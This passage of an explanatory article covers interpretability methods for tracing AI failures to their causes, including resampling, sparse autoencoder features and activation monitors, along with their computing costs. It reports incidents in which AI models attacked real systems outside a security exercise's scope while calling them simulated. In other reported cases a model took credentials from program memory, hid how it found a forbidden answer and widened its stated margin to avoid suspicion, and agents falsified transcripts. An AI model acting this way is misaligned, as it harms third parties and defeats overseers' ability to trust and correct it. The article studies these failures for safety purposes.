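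The comparison isn't quite even, because the separate copies had a direct question to answer and the model in the incident did not. That could explain the 27%, but probably not the 72%. So the model could recognise the evidence, and something in the context led it to read the same evidence differently. The comparison can't show which words did this, because it removes the whole context at once. The sentence about having no internet access and the model's own earlier reasoning are both obvious candidates.

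Shortly after the model committed to its harmful plan, about 88% of its answers to the team's questions acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By action 250 of nearly 1,900 in the transcript, the share had fallen to about 15%. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the team described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, compared with 13% otherwise.

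### Editing the transcript and continuing from there

If the model acted as it did because it thought its targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it stop. The team tested this by adding signs of a real or a simulated system to the latest tool output, then resampling. When they added signs of a real system just as the model was about to commit to its plan, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, whichever signs the team added.

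One line explicitly stating that the host was on the public internet was more effective. With that line, the model never continued with its original approach, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The stated belief therefore mattered, but the model seems to have needed certainty before it changed its approach.

The team also tried a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Its effect depended on how recently it had appeared:

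| Turns between the reminder and the action | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This is the clearest evidence in the investigation that particular words affected the behaviour, and the original prompt didn't contain them. None of the prompts in these incidents had specified which systems were in scope, and highlighting words in the original prompt could hardly have revealed that omission. The table also shows that the same words can have very different effects in different places. The reminder was less than half as effective three turns back, though a feature for "out of scope" would probably be active on it in every row.

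In a second incident, resampling separated two explanations that would have been hard to tell apart by reading the transcript. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Without any edits, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of resampled runs. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business left this at about 67%. Adding a banner to the company's system saying that access was not permitted reduced it to about 23%, mostly harmless reading of data, and a firmer note in the user's turn reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it took itself to be authorised, not on whether it thought the company was real. A heat map of the original transcript with the company's name highlighted would have been consistent with either explanation.

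Resampling with inserted text needs a control for the effect of inserting any text, just as prompt edits do. An unreleased Anthropic model had stopped attacking a system when it recognised a real company's name. When the team resampled from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. Starting its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real raised the rate to 100%, and starting it with a statement that the environment was simulated lowered the rate to zero. A neutral opening also raised the rate, to 14%, so compared with that control, the statement about a simulation lowered it by 14 percentage points rather than 5.5.

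### Weak evidence from inside the model

The team used NLAs to look for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), the NLA's descriptions suggested that the environment was real, although there was no such doubt in the surrounding text. With the other tool, the team found a small difference in the same direction. Words of uncertainty, such as "probably" and "perhaps", scored highly on 11.6% of tokens in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set.

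Anthropic calls this evidence weak and inconclusive by itself. NLAs often confabulate, so some of the 44 could be false, and it would help to know how often such descriptions appear in transcripts of exercises that really were simulated. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since a description of a "real" web page may mean only that the page loaded properly.

The answers to questions raised a similar problem. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the environment simulated and the actions harmless, several NLA samples described the model as rationalising, for example as "building a justification for continuing". These descriptions may just summarise the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

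Anthropic was more confident in the earlier system card for Mythos 5. It wrote that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware, while taking reckless actions in tests, that those actions were transgressive. The two statements are about different actions, so they don't contradict each other.

The team trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than resampling and interpretability, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the first two. This ranking is debatable, since the written reasoning had misled the company in July and the answers often contradicted each other. When the model said there was a small chance of causing real harm and the team asked why it was continuing, it retracted this in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

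Resampling seems the strongest of the four for finding causes, because it changes one thing and measures what happens. Anthropic partly agrees. It used language models to grade the results, and it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, like those from resampling, because a grader's errors are likely to affect both conditions.

### The institute's own experiments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a separate incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes a security exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had deliberately given the models internet access, unlike in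 Anthropic's incidents.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the most serious run for the institute, in which Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a software project and described that person as simulated. During long tasks, a summary replaces the model's earlier work, so the researchers could change the information it had without rewriting the whole transcript. They added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

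After about four edits, the model answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly had far more effect than the evidence in the edits.

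This result matters for readouts too, because a feature or an NLA description showing that the model represented the maintainer as a real person would have matched the model's answers but poorly predicted what it did next. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in six of the seven models they compared, although for some of them it depended on how they worded the question.

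The results of the 16 edits seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one plain statement about the public internet stopped the model from continuing by its original route. Position may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool output, while the institute's edits were in a summary that was soon further back in the context as the model took more actions. The reminders about scope lost much of their effect in the same way. Moving the institute's edits into the latest tool output would test this explanation.

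Both sets of experiments are also limited because the researchers simulated the environment for safety, and a model that notices this may behave differently. This problem will probably become more serious. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because the model recognised the simulation too often. The institute also suspects that Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models partly because it more often noticed that it might be in a test.

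### Looking for the cause in training

As in the Russian case, Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's biased reasoning. It found no single cause. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated. Many of these episodes came from computer tasks with a flaw that made the intended solution impossible. The environments really were simulated, but the model may have learned to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure. The rate fell during training, which suggests that the training wasn't consistently rewarding the habit.

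The strongest evidence came from training two versions of the model from the same halfway point. One became Mythos 5, and the other received more exercises designed to teach appropriate limits, such as tasks with a legitimate obstacle that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. In simulated tests, the reasoning of the version with extra exercises averaged 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Like editing a transcript to test the effect of a prompt, this comparison tests the effect of training by changing part of it. It shows that the extra exercises reduce biased reasoning, though the habit may have started elsewhere in training.

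## Whether the method can work on deployed systems

Anthropic and AISI each studied a few serious incidents closely. A company that runs a model for millions of people might want to use features for more routine work, such as explaining one failure after a customer reports it or attributing failures automatically across all its traffic.

Explaining a reported failure is easier because the investigator can spend an afternoon rerunning the model and discarding false leads by hand. She needs the same version of the model, a feature dictionary that fits it, and the full transcript, including the system prompt.

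Automatic attribution also needs a detector to identify bad replies, and when these are rare, even a small error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service generates 10 million replies a day and one in 10,000 is bad. A detector that catches 90% of the bad replies and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would flag 900 bad replies and about 100,000 good ones. More than 99% of the resulting explanations would then be about good replies.

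### The cost of computing

An illustrative dictionary might have 2 million features, with activations of 8,000 numbers each. That dictionary size is realistic, since Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use 2 million features, and *White-Box Interpretability*, a wiki page about one of Anthropic's models, lists feature numbers as high as 1,655,515.

To encode one activation, the SAE multiplies each of the 8,000 numbers by a matching number in each of the 2 million detectors and adds up the results. This takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's learned numbers that it uses on that token. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, encoding one token at one layer therefore adds

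$$\frac{2 \times (2 \times 10^{6}) \times 8{,}000}{2 \times 10^{11}} = \frac{3.2 \times 10^{10}}{2 \times 10^{11}} = 16\%$$

to the cost of the forward pass. Attribution needs further steps:

| Step | Operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Run the finished transcript through the model again | 2 × 10¹¹ | 100% |
| Encode the activation at one layer | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 16% |
| Backward pass through every layer | about 2 × 10¹¹ | about 100% |
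| Score 300 active features | 4.8 × 10⁶ | less than 0.01% |

The extra forward pass is needed because systems that serve models to customers normally discard the model's activations after using them. The backward pass takes less computation than in training because it doesn't calculate gradients for the weights. It also only has to go back as far as the SAE's layer. If that layer is two thirds of the way through the model, the backward pass takes about a third as much computation as a forward pass, and the three large steps together take about one and a half times as much as a forward pass. These figures leave out comparing tokens in attention, which takes a growing share of the computation as transcripts get longer.

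All this computation is negligible for one reported failure, but doing it for all traffic would raise the total to about two and a half times what serving the model takes, so a company would skip or delay most of it. It can run the backward pass only after a customer complains or a detector flags the reply. The readings on the system prompt don't change between conversations, so the company can calculate them once. If it only wants to watch 100 known features, it can compare each activation with just those 100 detectors, which takes less than 0.001% of the computation in a forward pass. That shortcut doesn't work for SAEs that keep only the strongest features on each token, because finding those requires calculating the strength of every feature.

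### What to keep

At two bytes per number, one activation takes up 16 kilobytes, so storing one layer's activations for a transcript of 100,000 tokens takes 1.6 gigabytes. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, notes that Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts. If each had 2,000 tokens, the activations from one layer would fill about 15 petabytes, while the text, at four bytes per token, would fill less than 4 terabytes.

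It is therefore much cheaper to keep the text and recalculate the activations when somebody needs them. Running all 481 million transcripts through the illustrative model and encoding one layer would take about 2.2 × 10²³ operations. A thousand chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would finish in about six and a half days. A large AI company could afford this for an important investigation, but probably not routinely.

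Recalculating activations only works if the company still has the model and an accurate transcript. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an incident where investigators had trouble with both. In July 2026, agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR also found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Running a falsified transcript through the model would produce activations the model never had during the incident. Companies therefore need to keep old versions of their models and store transcripts where agents can't change them.

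### Two hundred billion candidates

A transcript of 100,000 tokens and a dictionary of 2 million features give 2 × 10¹¹ feature-token pairs. If none of them affected the reply and their scores were normally distributed noise, about 57,000 pairs would still score more than five standard deviations above average, and the highest would be about 6.8 standard deviations above. An investigator who started with the highest-scoring pairs would find many striking but false explanations.

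Goodfire had similar trouble with a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes the company's public tool from 2024, which calculated a score for every feature on every token of a conversation. Adding up each feature's scores over all the tokens reliably picked out features that were interpretable and useful for steering. Showing the scores for each token separately, which is necessary for finding particular words, was "much less reliable". Goodfire gave no figures, and it judged reliability by whether the features worked for steering, so it didn't directly test whether the scores found the right words.

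Scoring only active features reduces the number of pairs to 30 million if each token has 300 active features. Only about nine of those pairs would exceed five standard deviations by chance. But the investigator would miss any feature that contributed by being absent, such as friendliness in the bicycle shop's prompt.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the scores for a good reply. This removes features that would make almost any reply more likely, but it does not remove random noise. If the errors in the two sets of scores are independent, the difference is about 1.4 times as noisy as either set.

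Pooling many failures reduces the noise. If the distrust feature on "guard" had a true score of two standard deviations, it would be hard to distinguish from the chance results in a single transcript. Averaged over 35 pairs of replies, as in OpenAI's first case study, the score would be about 12 standard errors above zero, much higher than any chance result.

Tokens at the same position in different agent transcripts don't correspond, so the investigator would have to add up each feature's scores within a transcript before averaging across transcripts, as Marks and colleagues did for prompts that differ in structure. In this example, an average feature is active on 15 of the 100,000 tokens, so adding up its scores makes the noise about four times larger. With 100 failures, a feature with one real effect of two standard deviations in each transcript would reach about 5 standard errors, and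 fewer than one of the 2 million features would be expected to score that high by chance. She could then rank the tokens in each transcript by their scores for that feature alone.

She should also set aside some of the failures for testing. If she picks the 20 best features using half of the failures and scores them again on the other half, the chance that noise pushes any of them above three standard errors is only about 3%. She would still have to change the prompt or ablate a feature to check whether the feature causes the failures or only accompanies them.

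### What companies use now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners, describes the largest published use of features on transcripts. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and looked for features that matched a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and distress. At intervals, it took a sample of transcripts from the model's training and processed them as follows:

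1. Record the highest strength that each chosen feature reached anywhere in the transcript.
2. Flag the transcript if this was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
3. Have Claude group the flagged transcripts and discard groups in which the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing fiction.
4. Review the most worrying groups by hand.

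The third step matters because each feature's threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts. If Anthropic had watched 100 features and the features had varied independently, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would have exceeded at least one threshold. Long transcripts are also more likely to exceed a threshold, since they give every feature more chances to reach a high value.

The scan found real problems. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its work would be scored. In another, a bug in the training task left the model with no tool for deleting files it had to delete. It decided to empty them instead, and a feature for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active as it considered this. The scan highlighted this plan rather than the missing tool that caused it.

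Another case in the system card shows the difference between detecting a concept and finding a cause. The model told a user that it lacked the credentials to sign a code change. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the system for credentials, and eventually tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Features for risky code and for persisting after failure were active during the search. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. The user's remark is an obvious possible cause, but the active features don't show whether it led to the search. Removing the remark and resampling from that point would be a better test.

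Automatic systems also can't treat a strong reading as proof that a feature encouraged the behaviour. When Anthropic strengthened the "unsafe and risky code" feature in this transcript, the model searched for credentials less often and refused more often. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model went back to ordinary methods. In some other cases, a moderate increase in a feature's strength made the bad behaviour more common and a large increase made it less common. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is wrong.

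The amount of output is also a problem, because even a short transcript can produce thousands or millions of feature readings. In June 2026, Anthropic published a possible remedy by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, the turn-averaged SAE. They average the activations over all the tokens in a conversation turn and train the SAE on these averages, so each turn produces a single list of features.

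In one example, the user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and a small Qwen model answers 95 instead of 88. The strongest features from an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. As descriptions of a whole turn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred lists of turn-averaged features to lists of ordinary ones 77% of the time. But when it used the features to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with ordinary features, which often capture specific words, and 74% with turn-averaged ones.

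Averaging removes the positions of the words, so an investigator could at most use a turn-averaged SAE to find which turn to examine. That would be useful in a long transcript. But averaging could also hide a brief cause, because a feature active on one token in a turn of 1,000 contributes only a thousandth of its strength to the average.

Companies mostly use simpler readouts to monitor models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that checks the company's internal traffic first with probes on activations, then with a model that reviews the transcript, an investigating agent and finally people. Running the probe first makes sense because it needs about 16,000 operations per token in the illustrative model, a two-millionth of what the dictionary needs. Goodfire also uses probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task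 is scored. It reports that the probes catch cases that another model misses when reading the written reasoning.

Anthropic runs production monitors based on translating activations into text, but according to Lindsey, its interpretability team does not think these tools are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that researchers still have a poor understanding of how well many new monitoring techniques work. Anthropic's team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. This work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so transcripts may reveal less in future.

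All of these systems detect a behaviour or a concept. No company seems to have described a deployed system that uses features to attribute bad outputs to words in the prompt. Goodfire's tool for Llama came closest. It calculated the necessary scores but displayed the totals for each feature rather than the words. Goodfire has since deprecated the demo and the developer interface.

### When the model's own text is part of the cause

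DeepMind's team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that most existing techniques struggle with agents and long chains of thought. In these cases, the words that led to a failure may be ones the model itself wrote or found.

In an example from the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted the answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features for cheating became active only after the answer appeared. An investigator who read only the original instructions would have missed the search result that led to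 the dishonesty.

A backward pass from the final output treats all earlier text as fixed, including text the model wrote. Suppose the shop's assistant writes in its notes that a customer is probably lying, and 40 turns later refuses a legitimate refund. Attribution may correctly trace the refusal mostly to that note. To find what led to the note, the developer has to run another backward pass from it, much as *Tokengeist* traces a conversation back one step at a time. Errors accumulate, so if each step finds the right source 90% of the time, a chain of five steps is right only about 59% of the time.

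Resampling could make this much easier. To study destructive actions, Anthropic cut transcripts off just before the action and let the model continue many times. An investigator could also cut a transcript at earlier points to find the turn at which the failure becomes likely, instead of tracing every step back to the start. If there is one clear jump in 200 turns, she can find it in about eight cuts by halving the range each time. A turn of 500 tokens leaves a billion feature-token pairs to search, compared with 200 billion in the whole transcript. However, rerunning an agent takes far more computation than rerunning a short prompt, and the failure may become likely gradually.

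### Customers who can't see the activations

The bicycle shop probably pays another company to run its model and receives only text, so its developer can't use an SAE, however good the dictionary is.

She can ask the model which sentence influenced its reply, but its answer may be unreliable. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. The models' explanations of their own answers were often unstable and were a poor match for the results of changing the input. Established methods that test the model from outside were much more trustworthy but took far more computation. The shop could use the model's explanation to choose what to test first, which in the study gave results of similar quality to the established methods with as little as a tenth of the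 computation.

The provider could use features to make the same kind of suggestion. It already has the activations, and could return a ranked list of the shop's sentences without revealing anything else about the model. But the shop would have to trust the provider's choice of features, and the provider may not want to publicise faults in its model.

Customers can get activations without the provider's help by using an open model. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, have been public since November 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of model performance. So customers no longer have to accept a weak model to get access to activations. They do need a lot of hardware, because the model's 3 trillion parameters would take up 1.5 terabytes of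 memory even at half a byte each. A small shop would more likely rent it from a hosting company, which could offer readouts as part of the service.

### A new dictionary for each model

A dictionary fits the activations of the model it was trained on, and companies release new models every few months. Training a new dictionary for one layer takes a manageable amount of computation. Suppose training uses 10 billion tokens and takes three times as many operations per token as encoding does. It would then take about 3 × 10²¹ operations, including the forward passes that produce the activations. That is roughly 86 days on the chip from the earlier example, or about two hours on 1,000 such chips.

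Covering every layer takes far more resources than covering one. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by a language model, reports that Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, a collection of dictionaries for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion parameters, so a similar collection for the biggest current models could be very expensive.

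Goodfire found that dictionaries trained on chat conversations worked better for controlling a chat model than dictionaries trained on web pages. It suspects this is because many influential features are active on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web pages don't contain. A company might therefore need a new dictionary when the way people use its model changes, even if the model stays the same.

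Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that developers can sometimes reuse a dictionary between versions of the same model. Anthropic trained its SAE on one snapshot of Mythos Preview and studied several early versions. It found, however, that the effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, so a fixed list of "dangerous" features could go out of date. Attribution is less affected by this problem because it calculates each feature's effect from the current model's gradients and needs only the features' directions to stay the same.

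Researchers may also be able to replace the dictionary with something smaller. In October 2026, Anthropic published the J++ lens, which turns an activation into a list of related words. The lens uses a single linear map for each layer. To make the map, it estimates how changes in an activation affect later parts of the model and averages the estimates over many tokens, giving little weight to the noisiest. For activations of 8,000 numbers, each map has 64 million entries, compared with 32 billion in the illustrative SAE. Anthropic released the code and some finished lenses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have done the same with NLAs for popular open models. Users of those models can therefore try a readout without training anything, though neither tool finds which words in the prompt caused the output.
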